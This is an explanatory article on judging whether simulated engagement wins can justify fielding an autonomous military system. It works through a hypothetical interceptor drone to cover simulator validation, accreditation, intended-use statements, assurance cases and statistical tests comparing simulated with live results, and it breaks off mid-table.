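# When Simulated Wins Can Justify Fielding an Autonomous System

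## What a simulated win is and who decides on fielding

An autonomous system is a machine, such as an aircraft, a ground vehicle or a weapon, that senses its surroundings and chooses its own actions without a person steering it from moment to moment. Developers usually test it many times in a simulator, a computer model of the machine and its surroundings, before it has done much in the physical world. A simulated win is a success under the simulator's own scoring rules. Fielding means putting the system into operational use, either fully or within set limits. The official who decides whether to approve fielding therefore often has few real-world results and must judge how far the simulated ones can make up for that.

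### The interceptor drone

A hypothetical company has built a small interceptor drone to protect a supply depot from attack drones. A soldier authorises each launch. The interceptor then finds the attacker with its own camera, chases it and destroys it by ramming it. An engagement is one interceptor, already in the air, against one attacker. In the company's simulator, the interceptor has won 900 of 1,000 engagements. The army that wants to buy it requires it to win at least 72% of real engagements.

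That seems to be a wide margin. If the simulated engagements were a fair sample of real ones, the drone would still qualify even if 180 of its 900 wins would have been losses over a real depot. Chance is a minor concern, because 1,000 runs are enough to estimate the win rate inside the simulator to within about two percentage points, and 10,000 would estimate it more precisely. But extra runs don't measure how far the simulated rate is from the real one. This difference, called the sim-to-real gap, is the hard part of judging any simulated record.

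The army could in principle fly 1,000 real engagements instead, but each would use up a target drone and usually an interceptor, and would need a safe area for the wreckage to fall. The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation for Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2025) gives the usual grounds for simulating, which are that a live test of the whole system would be unsafe, infeasible or prohibitively expensive. Infeasibility matters most for weapons meant to face a capable enemy, because a test range has few of that enemy's weapons and cannot reproduce how the rest would behave in a war. *Guidance on the Validation of Models and Simulation* (2016), from the Pentagon's independent test office (DOT&E, for Director, Operational Test and Evaluation), illustrates this problem with systems designed for "anti-access/area denial" environments, where an enemy's missiles, sensors and jammers keep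 outside forces away.

Simulation still does not replace flight testing. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) says simulation is most effective as a complement to live testing and lists overreliance on simulated results as a risk.

### How a simulator produces a win

A model, in the definition of the Department of Defense's *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024), is a physical, mathematical or otherwise logical representation of something, and a simulation is a method for implementing a model over time. For the interceptor, the model is a set of equations and rules: how thrust turns into speed, how well the camera picks out a distant object, how the attacker flies. The simulator stores a list of numbers, called the state, that describes the engagement at one instant, including the position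 and velocity of both drones, the battery charge and the wind. It then moves the state forward in short steps. At each step the simulator

1. computes what the interceptor's camera would show, given the current state;
2. passes that image to the control policy, the program that maps what a system senses to what it does, and receives a command such as "bank left, full thrust";
3. works out the resulting forces and updates every velocity and position;
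4. checks whether the engagement has ended, and scores it if so.

The simplest position update is x(t + Δt) = x(t) + v(t)·Δt, where x is position, v is velocity and Δt is the length of the step. Suppose Δt is 0.02 seconds and the scoring rule awards a win when the two drones are within half a metre of each other before the attacker reaches the depot. In a head-on pass at a combined 70 metres per second, the drones close 1.4 metres between checks, but the stretch in which they are near enough to count is only one metre long. So in about three of every ten dead-centre hits, the interceptor would pass straight through the attacker between two checks and the simulator would record a miss. This error lowers the interceptor's win count, while other errors raise it above what the interceptor would achieve in reality.

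The mix of engagements matters as much as the physics. Each of the 1,000 runs starts from random draws of wind, light and approach, and the attackers follow routes that the developer fixed in advance. Suppose the interceptor beat 95% of 800 slow attackers and 70% of 200 fast ones. That gives 760 plus 140 wins, the same 900. In the same simulator, the interceptor would win 82.5% of engagements against an enemy who sent equal numbers of each, and 70%, which is below the requirement, against one who sent only fast drones.

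### Live, virtual and constructive simulation

Militaries classify simulations by whether the people and systems in them are real. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) calls a simulation live if real people operate real systems, virtual if real people operate simulated systems, and constructive if simulated people operate simulated systems. A pilot in a cockpit trainer takes part in a virtual simulation. The interceptor's 1,000 engagements were constructive because no real person or aircraft took part.

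These categories fit autonomous systems a little awkwardly because nobody operates the interceptor once it is in the air. The control policy in the simulator can also be the same program that will fly the real drone, and the Department of Defense, in its guidebook on autonomous systems, recommends using the actual software wherever practical. A constructive record may then contain one real component among many simulated ones, and it helps to identify which one is real.

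Constructive simulations often run faster than real time, which is much of their appeal. A thousand one-minute engagements take nearly 17 hours in real time but ten minutes at a hundred times that speed. However, according to the same guidebook, some decision software runs properly only in real time, and running it faster can make the simulation less realistic. If the interceptor's onboard computer needs a tenth of a second to process an image, and the fast simulator supplies the result instantly, the simulated drone reacts faster than the real one.

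Testers can also mix the types. A real interceptor might fly over an empty range while software adds a simulated attacker to its camera feed, which tests the airframe and the flight computer without putting a second aircraft at risk. This is a live trial of the drone's flying, but the enemy is still simulated.

### Training and testing in the same simulator

Engineers can write a control policy by hand, but increasingly they train one by repeated simulated play, a method called reinforcement learning. The policy starts as a neural network with random settings, so the simulated drone flies more or less at random. After each engagement the simulator returns a reward, perhaps 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, often with small bonuses for getting closer to the target. A training algorithm adjusts the network to make actions that led to high rewards more likely. Over perhaps millions of engagements,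 the random flying turns into pursuit. Throughout training, all the information the policy receives about air, light and attackers comes from the simulator.

The developer then needs to find out how good the policy is. A second simulator would be expensive to build, and the measurements needed to make it realistic are scarce; the Department of Defense's guidebook lists both problems. So the developer usually runs the 1,000 test engagements in the simulator where the drone practised, with fresh random draws.

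Fresh draws of wind and approach route guard against a policy scoring well by memorising answers, as separate test data does in machine learning. But the simulator's equations stay the same. If the simulated camera is too sharp, it is too sharp in training and in every test engagement. The policy may have come to depend on that sharpness during training, and the error would not show up in the 90%. The Department advises using independent, government-owned simulators, separate from the developer's goals. That helps with bias and some errors, but two simulators based on the same few measurements of the same camera can still share the same error.

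### Verification, validation and accreditation

Three checks stand between a simulator and an official decision, and people mix them up constantly. The Department of Defense defines them as follows, in slightly shortened form:

- **Verification** determines whether a simulator accurately represents its developer's description and specifications.
- **Validation** determines how accurately the simulator represents the real world, from the perspective of a specific intended use.
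- **Accreditation** is the official certification that the simulator is acceptable for a specific purpose.

The half-metre rule shows a verification failure. If the specification called for a win whenever the drones touch, a program that checks for contact only every 0.02 seconds does not meet it, and a programmer could find the fault without testing real drones.

Suppose the specification states that the interceptor's camera detects any attacker within 800 metres. When programmers test the simulator, the simulated camera detects an attacker at 799 metres but not at 801, so the simulator passes verification. Then a test team takes the real camera outside at dusk, with the sun low behind the target, and the camera detects nothing beyond 300 metres. The code still matches the specification, but the specification is wrong about the camera's range at dusk, so the simulator fails validation for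 engagements at that time. The 800-metre figure might be accurate at noon, which is why the definition ties validation to an intended use, the written statement of which question people will use the results to answer and how.

Validating the simulated enemy is a separate task. In the United States, the Defense Intelligence Agency has the final word on whether a simulation accurately represents foreign forces and their capabilities. The interceptor's developer may know its own airframe better than anyone, but it is not the authority on how a foreign attack drone flies.

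### Who decides, and in what order

The developer, normally a company, builds the system and often the simulator too. A government programme manager is responsible for getting the system developed, produced and supported, and answers for its cost, schedule and performance. Both have good reasons to want the interceptor to succeed.

The test agency is independent of them. Under the Department of Defense's instruction on operational testing, each US military department has an operational test agency that reports directly to the head of its service and plans, runs and evaluates operational tests. It is also the accreditation authority, the body that approves a simulator for an intended use, when the simulator's results will support the agency's judgement of how well a system works in operation. Older guidance from DOT&E likewise required the agency to make its own assessment before accrediting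 a simulator. The Department of Defense's manual *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024) now sets out the procedure.

The official who approves fielding comes last. In American programmes, this is generally the milestone decision authority, who decides whether a programme may move to its next stage.

Testing normally runs in this order:

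1. **Developmental test.** The developer and government engineers look for faults while they can still fix them cheaply. Most simulated engagements belong here.
2. **Readiness review.** Reviewers examine the results so far, the remaining technical risks and the safety certifications, and decide whether the system is ready for operational test.
3. **Operational test.** Trained military users operate equipment representative of what the factory will deliver, under realistic combat conditions. The developer's employees may take part only as far as they would in real missions.
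4. **Release.** The test agency reports, and the approving official decides on production or fielding. For programmes on its oversight list, DOT&E writes an independent report as well, and the largest programmes may not go beyond low-rate production until it has done so.

Some routes to fielding are quicker. A programme that answers an urgent need can field a system in under two years and leave part of the testing until after deployment, and a limited assessment can support early fielding in one theatre. A small, cheap interceptor is the kind of system that might take one of these routes, and the fielding decision then depends more on the simulated record.

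Independent oversight of testing has also shrunk. Scanlon reported in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E cut from 126 authorised civilian positions to 30 in May 2025; the number had risen to 45 by September. The office's oversight list fell from 265 programmes to 173 in a year, and by February 2026 it covered just 15 of roughly 110 active efforts in the "middle tier" of acquisition, one of the Pentagon's fast routes. GAO, the audit arm of Congress, found in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Terrill reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (August 2026) that the office had removed all its public reports from its website.

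Hegseth justifies speed by saying "we mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". The argument is serious, since a depot with no interceptor loses every engagement. But this approach leaves an approving official with fewer independent people to question a simulated record, and outsiders with less to check it against.

### Accrediting the simulator is not approving the drone

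The Department of Defense classes accrediting a simulator as a "program decision", a technical step that informs larger decisions, and fielding a system as an "acquisition decision". Accreditation covers only a stated region of the operating envelope, the range of conditions in which the system is meant to work.

Either approval can come without the other. The test agency might accredit the interceptor's simulator for daylight engagements, run its own attackers through it and find that the drone wins 65% of the time. The simulator is then good enough to rely on, but its result is a reason to reject the drone. Or the agency might refuse accreditation because of the camera, and the approving official might still field the drone based on live trials.

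Even if the simulator were accredited and the 90% were correct, part of the decision would remain open, because operational testers judge a system's effectiveness and also its suitability, which includes reliability, maintenance, safety and training. The company's simulated engagements all begin with the interceptor in the air. If the real one fails to launch one time in four, a 90% success rate after launch means it will stop 67.5% of attackers, which is below the depot defenders' 72%.

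## Stating what the simulation has to show

Somebody has to write down how the company's 900 simulated wins relate to the army's 72% requirement before anyone can check the connection. The Department of Defense's guidebook on simulation recommends nine steps for validating a simulator, the first of which is to write the intended-use statement. Choosing measures, setting the acceptable error and comparing the simulator with real data all come later. If a company starts from its 90% simulated win rate instead, it can usually find some claim that the number supports.

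### From 900 wins to a fielding decision

To get from the simulated record to "field the drone", an official has to accept five premises:

1. The simulator is accurate in the conditions that matter.
2. It stays accurate for the behaviour that this particular system shows.
3. The simulated opponents represent the real ones.
4. The score measures what the users need.
5. The version that the company tested is the version that the army will field.

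None of these five premises has to be perfectly true, because the interceptor has an 18-point margin. But an official who is 90% sure of each one, and whose doubts are independent, should be only about 59% sure that all five hold (0.9 to the fifth power).

Measurements can falsify the first premise directly, as the dusk test of the camera did. The second is easier to overlook. If engineers flew the real drone through ordinary turns and climbs, its path might closely match the simulated one. But the control policy may have learned to strike the attacking drone from close behind, flying through its turbulent wake, which the simulator leaves out. The simulator would then be accurate for ordinary flight but not for the flying that produced most of the wins. A few real flights through another drone's wake would expose the problem. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026), a robotics paper, similarly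 warns that even minor differences between simulation and reality can make it hard to turn a better simulated score into better real performance.

A captured attack drone that flies faster than any in the simulator would count against the third premise. The Department of Defense distinguishes statistical uncertainty, which shrinks as testers collect more samples, from knowledge uncertainty, which comes from missing information. Its example of knowledge uncertainty is a foreign weapon whose capabilities nobody knows well. The premise can also be true on the day of the decision and false six months later, because the enemy can buy different drones.

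The fourth premise fails if the simulator counts a collision between the drones as a win, but the damaged attacker still falls on the fuel tanks and explodes. The Department of Defense advises against validating a simulator on overall mission success, which here would mean whether the depot survives, because such outcomes are very uncertain and live tests can seldom estimate them. It prefers narrower measures, such as the range at which an aircraft is detected or the share of engagements that succeed. So the army has to validate the simulator on a narrow measure, then argue separately that doing well on that measure keeps the depot safe.

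The fifth premise takes the least work to check. It is probably also the easiest to make false, because a software update or a new camera supplier is enough. The Department of Defense's 2024 instruction on simulators requires the paperwork to identify the simulator's version. For the interceptor, the army would also need the versions of the drone's software and hardware.

### Which claims need the most evidence

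Some uses of a simulator need only part of this argument. In *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model*, Hodges (1991) wrote that the central models in combat analysis were "arguably almost entirely unvalidated" and that most always would be. He still found six legitimate uses for such models. For an autonomous system, it helps to separate four claims, each of which needs more evidence than the one before.

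**Finding faults** requires the least from a simulator. If the simulated interceptor dives into the ground whenever the sun is straight ahead, engineers can look for the cause in its software or recreate the situation with a real drone. A false alarm wastes some of their time. They don't need representative attackers or an accurate win rate, because they can check each fault individually. But a simulator may turn up no faults simply because it lacks the conditions that cause them.

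**Ranking two designs** needs the simulator's errors to affect both designs about equally. Write each simulated win rate as s = r + e, where r is the real rate and e is the simulator's error. Then for designs A and B,

s_A − s_B = (r_A − r_B) + (e_A − e_B).

If the simulator overrates designs A and B by 15 points each, the errors cancel and the comparison between them is correct. The errors don't cancel if the simulated camera is too sharp and A relies on a camera while B relies on radar.

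Recent work on robot arms suggests that simulators can rank control policies well while getting their success rates wrong. *DREAM* (2026) tested three policies on two tasks, putting a block in a bowl and packing fruit, both in a simulated reconstruction and on the real robot. The simulator ranked the policies correctly on both tasks, but its success rates were 7 to 14 percentage points too low in every case but one. Three policies have only six possible orders, so random guessing would get both rankings right about once in 36 tries. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports a stronger test, with eight policies and a rank correlation of 0.970 (1 would mean an identical order) between the simulator and a real-world leaderboard.

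A ranking mistake matters more when the misordered policies differ more in real performance. *SimFoundry* (2026) accounts for this with a measure called mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, it takes the largest real performance gap among the misordered pairs that include that policy, then averages these gaps over all the policies. If a simulator compares only two interceptors and ranks them in the wrong order, the measure is 2 percentage points when their real win rates are 80% and 78%, and 30 points when they are 80% and 50%.

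*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) judges simulators more by whether they preserve rankings and patterns of failure than by whether they match real success rates. This makes sense for a laboratory choosing which policy to develop, but it isn't enough for an army that requires a minimum win rate, because the better of two interceptors might still win only 60% of the time.

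**Predicting a win rate inside a stated envelope** needs all five premises, with the opponents limited to a stated mix. Subtracting a standard correction from the simulated rate won't work, because the error has no consistent sign. The simulator in *DREAM* was too pessimistic, while in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) policies tended to score slightly higher in simulation than in reality on three of four tasks. The evidence has to come from comparing the particular simulator with the particular system, in enough of the envelope to matter. The Department of Defense's manual on simulators for operational testing lets testers without live data extrapolate from physical laws if they quantify the uncertainty, but warns that the gap may prevent accreditation altogether. Bigelow and Davis (2003), in *Assessing the Validity of Uncertain Models*, note that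 validation is relatively straightforward when a model uses settled theories and reliable data, which is much truer of a model of the interceptor's airframe than of a model of the enemy.

**Predicting a win rate against a free opponent** is the hardest, because the claim is about the lowest win rate the enemy can force, which may be far below the average over attackers the developer chose. Even an enemy who could choose only the speed of its drones would send the fast ones, which cut the simulated rate to 70% in the earlier example. That figure is uncertain, since 200 runs against fast attackers are too few to tell 70% from 72% reliably. A real enemy also has options that nobody put into the simulator.

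Under the American law quoted in the National Academies' *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998), an assessment of a major programme based exclusively on computer modelling or simulation does not count as operational testing.

### Can anyone validate a simulator?

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, argued that models of natural systems cannot be validated. Natural systems are open, so modellers never know all the inputs, and something outside the model can always intervene. Different models can also produce the same output, so a match with observations doesn't show which model is right. Two errors may cancel each other, often without anyone being able to tell. A model that fits the past can still fail later. They cite a review of five studies that checked earlier models' predictions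 and found that none of the models had predicted the future accurately. They concluded that agreement with data gives a model partial support at best, and that a model's main value is to guide further study.

The interceptor's simulator could easily have errors that cancel. Its coarse time steps remove some real hits and its sharp camera adds false ones, so the 90% might be about right at noon. At dusk the camera error grows while the time-step error stays the same, so the two no longer cancel and the 90% is too high.

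The philosopher Wendy Parker (2020) argues in *Model Evaluation* that evaluators should test whether a model is adequate for a purpose, not whether it is true. Modellers usually know from the start that some of their assumptions are false, so there is little point in testing whether the whole model is true. Parker defines two kinds of adequacy. A model is adequate in a single instance if using it that time achieves the purpose. It is adequate for a type of use if it would very likely achieve the purpose whenever people used it that way. An official needs the second kind, because a bad simulator can lead to a good decision once by luck.

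On this view, adequacy depends on the target, the user, the method, the circumstances and the goal together. An interceptor simulator might be adequate when a test agency runs it in real time for daylight engagements, but inadequate when the company runs it at a hundred times that speed. Earlier successes count only as far as the earlier use resembles the new one. If the simulator closely matched flights over a flat range, that gives only weak support for using it for a depot in a gusty valley.

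Parker accepts that a model can be adequate because its errors reliably offset each other. The evaluator then needs a reason to expect the errors to keep offsetting each other, and must test that expectation. For the interceptor, this means comparing simulated detection ranges and miss distances separately with real ones, as well as comparing the win rate. Oreskes and colleagues are closer to the Department of Defense on this than their language suggests, because they object to treating validation as proof that a model is true, and the Department asks only how accurate a simulator is for a stated use.

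They also anticipated the "adequate for a given purpose" reply. In a note, they objected that it leaves open whether the purpose itself is a good standard. In their example, the purpose was to comply with federal regulations. The objection is fair, because no test of the simulator can show that stopping 72% of attackers is enough to protect a depot. But it is an objection to the army's requirement, which the army has to defend anyway.

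Their point about the future is harder to answer. An enemy may well respond to the interceptor, whereas groundwater doesn't change its behaviour because someone has modelled it. When evaluators can't establish adequacy for one purpose, Parker advises them to look for a related purpose that is easier to achieve. An army that can't justify a win rate for next year might justify one for the attackers it has seen this spring, or might use the simulator only to choose between two designs. This seems right, but it means some fielding decisions will need evidence that the simulator can't provide.

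Evaluators also have to know the purpose. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, argues that adequacy for purpose can be a poor test when the people who produce data are separate from the people who use it. Her example is from microbiome research, but the interceptor has a similar split, since the company builds the simulator and the army relies on its results. A written statement of the intended use helps to close that gap.

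### Writing the intended-use statement

The Department of Defense's 2024 instruction defines a "specific intended use" as a detailed statement that covers

- the class of problem, such as fielding decisions or trade-off studies;
- how people will apply the simulator, for example with real hardware or human operators in the loop, or through many random runs;
- the kinds of output, such as engineering measures, statistics or visualisations.

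The first part largely determines how much evidence the simulator needs. A trade-off study may need only a correct ranking, while a fielding decision with a threshold needs a win rate. The Department's guidebook adds the range of conditions, how much of that range live data will cover, and the largest acceptable difference between simulated and live results. Its manual also calls for proper and improper uses.

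A bad statement for the interceptor would be:

> The simulator will demonstrate the interceptor's effectiveness against attack drones in support of fielding.

It gives no conditions, measure or acceptable error, and the word "demonstrate" presupposes the answer. Oreskes and colleagues criticized the same habit in nuclear waste research, where one group had defined the first step of validation as developing a strategy for demonstrating compliance.

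A good one might be:

> The army will use simulator version 4.1 to help decide whether to field the interceptor (flight software 2.3, camera B) at supply depots. The simulation must test whether an interceptor already in the air will stop at least 72% of single attackers far enough away that their wreckage cannot reach the depot, in daylight and in winds up to 10 metres per second. The test agency will run 1,000 random engagements in real time with the interceptor's actual flight software. It will report win rates separately for slow and fast attackers, along with detection ranges and miss distances. Intelligence staff, not the company, will supply the attackers' speeds and routes and the expected share of each type. Live trials will cover both types of attacker and the full range of wind. For either type, the simulated win rate may exceed the real one by at most 10 percentage points. Nobody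 may use these results to predict performance at dusk or at night, under jamming, against several attackers at once, or against attackers that react to the interceptor. The results do not cover launch failures.

The 10-point limit is stricter than the 18-point margin because a short live trial can't measure the error exactly. Having separate rates for slow and fast attackers lets an official recalculate the overall rate in a minute if new intelligence shows that the enemy's mix has changed. Suppose the new runs again give 95% against slow attackers and 70% against fast ones, and the simulator overstates both by the full 10 points. The real rates are then 85% and 60%, and the interceptor meets the requirement as long as no more than 52% of attackers are fast.

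### Recording the argument in an assurance case

An intended-use statement says what the simulator has to show. An assurance case records why anyone should believe that it has shown it. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems describes the method: start with a top-level claim, divide it into subclaims until each is specific enough to test, link each to evidence with an explicit argument, and list possible "defeaters", which are reasons the claim might be false. For the interceptor, the part of the case that deals with the second premise might look like this:

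- **Claim:** The interceptor will win at least 72% of engagements under the stated conditions.
  - **Subclaim:** The simulator is accurate for the manoeuvres that the interceptor uses.
    - **Argument:** Most simulated wins use one manoeuvre, an approach from close behind, so testers can check it with real flights.
    - **Evidence:** In 12 real flights of this manoeuvre, the drone stayed within a metre of its simulated path.
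    - **Defeater:** The drone flew all 12 without another aircraft ahead, so it never met a wake. *Unresolved.*

The last line keeps the 12 flights from looking like good support, so the official can ask for a thirteenth flight behind a target drone or knowingly accept the risk.

The guidebook also points to AMLAS, a process for building assurance cases for autonomous systems with machine-learning components, but warns that assurance cases take a lot of work and are hard to turn into an overall level of confidence. A company that writes its own case has little reason to look hard for defeaters, so the army should probably have someone else look for them. The links in an assurance case are most useful when something changes. If the company releases flight software 2.4, the army can trace which evidence came from version 2.3 and decide what to repeat.

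## Comparing the simulator with live data

Once the army has written down what the interceptor's simulator is for, testers can compare it with real flights. *Handbook on Statistical Design and Analysis*, by Wojton, Avery and colleagues (2019) at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organisation, sets out the nine validation steps that the Department of Defense recommends. Testers choose measures and an acceptable error, list the conditions likely to affect the results, and work out how much data they need. They then alternate between simulated and live tests, improving the simulator each time, and verify the finished version before the final comparison. Testers should set the acceptable error before they see the comparison, because otherwise they could choose a limit that the simulator happens to meet.

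### Choosing what to measure

The measure officials care about is often a poor one for validating a simulator. *Best Practices for Statistically Validating Modeling and Simulation (M&S) Tools* (McGinnity, Freeman and Dickinson, 2015) gives the example of a missile programme that can afford few live shots. Officials want to know the probability of a kill, but the testers validate the simulator on miss distance because it records how close each shot came, not just whether it killed the target. Suppose a simulated interceptor drone passes within 20 centimetres of the attacker's centre on average, and the real one within 45. The real drone might still win all of its first five engagements, so only the distances would reveal the error.

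One measure can also miss an error that another catches. *Evaluation Framework for Assessing Validation Methods on Modeling and Simulation Models* (Su, McCarty and colleagues, 2022) tested how well several statistical checks could tell apart simulated missile flights from two similar scenarios. The check already in use accepts a flight if more than 90% of its time samples lie within 2.5 standard deviations of the average for the comparison flights. It was right almost every time on height and vertical speed, but its average accuracy over four measures was 76.1%, which implies only about 52% on the other two, ground range and its rate of change. The check still worked as a whole because a flight had to pass on all four measures.

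The interceptor's testers could check their own comparison in the same way. They could shorten the simulated camera's range on purpose, treat ten of the resulting runs as live flights, and see whether the comparison detects the fault.

### Choosing the conditions

Live flights are scarce, so testers have to choose their conditions carefully. The Department of Defense's guidebook describes a test of a system that protects helicopters from heat-seeking missiles, in which covering every combination of five factors would take 162 runs. A designed experiment, which varies several factors at once in a planned pattern, needs about 34. Those runs give testers an 80% chance of detecting the effect of each factor and each pair of factors, provided the effects are twice as large as the random variation between runs. To detect effects half that size, testers would need roughly four times as many runs.

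Testers can run a simulator enough times to use a space-filling design, which spreads the runs across the whole operating envelope. In a Latin hypercube, a common type, ten runs with two factors, such as wind speed and attacker speed, would divide each factor's range into ten bands and use every band exactly once. A design that always paired strong wind with fast attackers would meet this rule but leave most combinations untested, so testers choose a version that also keeps the points far apart. The company's 1,000 random engagements estimate an average well, but may include very few that combine strong wind, a low sun and a fast attacker.

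The guidebook's rule of thumb is ten runs per continuous factor, multiplied by the number of combinations of the other factors. With four continuous factors, three kinds of attacker and two kinds of terrain, that is 10 × 4 × 6 = 240 runs. This is a starting point, and a simulator with random outputs also needs repeated runs at the same settings.

Testers can then fit a metamodel, a simple statistical model that predicts the simulator's output from its inputs. Haman and Miller (2022), in *Metamodeling Techniques for Verification and Validation of Modeling and Simulation Data*, recommend them for checking simulators. Miller (2023), in *Statistical Methods Development Work for M&S Validation*, illustrates the method with a paper-aeroplane simulator and 300 runs that varied the launch speed, launch angle and design of the plane. The flight distances had ridges and several peaks, which a typical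 live-test design would have missed. For simulators with random outputs, he recommends a generalised additive model, which for two factors has the form

y = α + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + ε,

where y is the output, α is a constant, each f is a curve estimated from the runs and ε is random variation. If y is the interceptor's detection range and x₁ is haze, engineers can plot f₁ and look at it. A detection range that increases with haze points to a fault, and they can find it without flying. A steep curve shows where live flights would be most useful. But the metamodel's error bars cover only how well it imitates the simulator, and Miller stresses that validation always requires live data.

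### Keeping the validation data separate

The Department of Defense's manual forbids validating a simulator with data that engineers used to create, fit or train it. Suppose the interceptor wins 15 of its first 20 live engagements. Engineers adjust the simulated camera until the interceptor also wins 75% of its simulated engagements, then report that the simulator matches the live data. The adjustment guaranteed that match, so it isn't evidence that the simulator is accurate. An interceptor with a real win rate of 60% would win at least 15 of 20 engagements about one time in eight. If that were the real rate in this example, the tuned simulator would overstate it by 15 points while still matching the live result.

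Engineers can easily break this rule by accident. If they build five versions of the simulator and keep the one that best matches the reserved flights, they have used those flights for fitting. Splitting one afternoon's flights at random is also weak protection, because both groups share the same weather and perhaps the same target drone. Reserving all the flights from a whole day, or from a different site, is a stronger test.

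The rule also affects the budget. Under the manual's process, engineers repeatedly predict a live result, fly the test and use what they learn to improve the simulator. Each time they use flights to improve it, they need new flights for the next validation.

### Matching live and simulated runs

A live flight in gusty wind is no test of a simulator that ran in calm air. The manual therefore requires live data to be directly comparable with the simulated runs that support the final evaluation. For the interceptor, testers could

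1. write down the simulator's prediction before the flight;
2. record the actual wind, light and attacker's route during the flight;
3. run the simulator several hundred times under those recorded conditions;
4. find where the live miss distance falls among the simulated ones;
5. look for patterns across flights.

A single flight seldom provides enough evidence to judge a simulator, but several flights together can. Fisher's combined probability test combines their p-values into X = −2 Σ ln p, where each p is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the simulator were right. Suppose six flights under different conditions each give a p-value of 0.15. Each is weak evidence against the simulator, but together they give X = 22.8 and a combined p-value of 0.03. McGinnity and colleagues consider the method reasonable when testers have only one live shot per condition,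 though one very bad flight can dominate the result.

They advise against averaging over different conditions. If the simulated detection range is 100 metres too short for slow attackers and 100 metres too long for fast ones, the average error over equal numbers of each is zero. A regression can keep the conditions apart:

detection range = β₀ + β₁(live or simulated) + β₂(attacker type) + β₃(live or simulated × attacker type) + ε.

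Here β₃ measures whether the simulator's error depends on the type of attacker. The US Navy used this kind of model to check a simulator of ships defending themselves against cruise missiles, with only one live shot for each of four threats. McGinnity and colleagues call it a relatively weak test, and with so few shots it couldn't distinguish a consistent error in the simulator from a wrong amount of random variation. In *Development of Wald-Type and Score-Type Statistical Tests to Compare Live Test Data*, Metts and Miller (2023) fitted one regression to live torpedo tests and another to simulated ones, then tested whether the two differed.

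When the only live results are wins and losses, testers can compare them with the simulator's predicted probabilities using, for example, the Brier score. This is the average of (p − y)², where p is the predicted chance of a win and y is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The Department of Defense notes that a score above 0.25 is no better than flipping a coin. That threshold is very lenient for the interceptor, because a simulator that overstates the chance of a win by 15 percentage points could still meet it. If the simulator predicts a 90% chance every time and the drone actually wins 75% of the time, the expected score is 0.75 × 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.81 = 0.21.

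### Why finding no difference proves little

In many validation studies, testers assume the simulator is right and reject it only if the live data strongly contradict it. Suppose the simulator predicts that a drone will win 90% of its engagements, the real rate is 75%, and the army flies ten live engagements. The testers accept at most a 5% chance of rejecting an accurate simulator. A drone that really won 90% of the time would have a 1.3% chance of winning six or fewer of the ten, and a 7% chance of winning seven or fewer, so the testers reject the simulator only if the drone wins six or fewer.

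If the simulator predicts a 90% win rate for a drone that actually wins 75% of its engagements, the comparison with live data will catch the error only 22% of the time. The army would need about 40 live engagements to have an 80% chance of catching it.

Robinson and Froese (2004), in *Model validation using equivalence tests*, point out the perverse result that the weaker the test, the more likely the model is to pass. A company that wants its simulator approved therefore has a reason to fly as few live trials as possible. Robinson (2019), in *Testing Simulation Models Using Frequentist Statistics*, likewise warns that too little data can lead to spurious validation.

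The Department of Defense's guidebook acknowledges that these tests cannot prove agreement, but its examples are less careful. In one, it concludes that a model "could be considered valid" after finding no significant difference between simulated and live radar detection ranges. In another, it compares 8 successes in 22 simulated runs with 1 success in 4 live trials and finds no evidence against the model. With only four live trials, the test would have rejected the model at the 5% level only if all four had succeeded. If the real success rate were 75%, about twice the simulated rate, the test would reject the model only 32% of the time.

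Very large samples cause the opposite problem. With enough data, testers can detect a difference of half a percentage point between simulated and real win rates, which is too small to matter when defending a depot.

### Testing for equivalence

Equivalence testing reverses the starting assumption, so that the simulator fails unless the data show it is close enough to reality. Let μ be the average of some measure and δ the largest acceptable error. The two hypotheses are

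H₀: |μ_sim − μ_live| ≥ δ (the simulator is unacceptable);

H₁: |μ_sim − μ_live| < δ (the simulator is acceptable).

For n matched flights, let d be the average difference between live and simulated results, and s the standard deviation of those differences. Testers accept the simulator only if both

d − t·s/√n > −δ and d + t·s/√n < δ,

where t is about 1.73 for 20 flights and a 5% test. In other words, the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference must lie inside the acceptable limits. It is a 90% interval because testers run a separate 5% test in each direction. Eurachem's *TOST leaflet* applies the same rule to chemical measurements.

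Suppose the limit on the difference in detection range is 40 metres, the average live range in 20 flights is 15 metres shorter than the simulated one, and s is 60 metres. The interval runs from −38 to +8 metres, which is within the limit, so the simulator passes. If the average difference were 20 metres, the interval would run from −43 to +3, and the simulator would fail even though 20 is well below 40. The army could fly more trials to narrow the interval, and the company would now have a reason to ask for them. A simulator can match the average and still predict individual flights poorly, so *A regression-based equivalence test for model validation* (2005) checks both the average and the individual predictions.

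Win rates need far more flights. The army's intended-use statement allows the simulated rate to exceed the real one by at most 10 percentage points, so only one direction matters. With a simulated rate of 90%, the testers must show that the real rate is above 80%. The number of live engagements they need is roughly

n = [1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²,

where p₀ is the lowest acceptable rate, 0.80, and p₁ is the rate if the simulator is exactly right, 0.90. The 1.645 limits the chance of passing an unacceptable simulator to 5%, and the 0.842 gives an accurate one an 80% chance of passing. The formula gives 83, and an exact calculation shows that 82 engagements are enough, of which the drone must win at least 72. Both treat the simulated rate as known exactly, which is reasonable after many thousands of runs.

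| Test of a simulator that predicts 90% | Live engagements | Chance of passing if the real rate is 90% | Chance of passing if the real rate is 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No difference | 10 | 99% | 78% |
| No difference | 40 | 96% | 18% |
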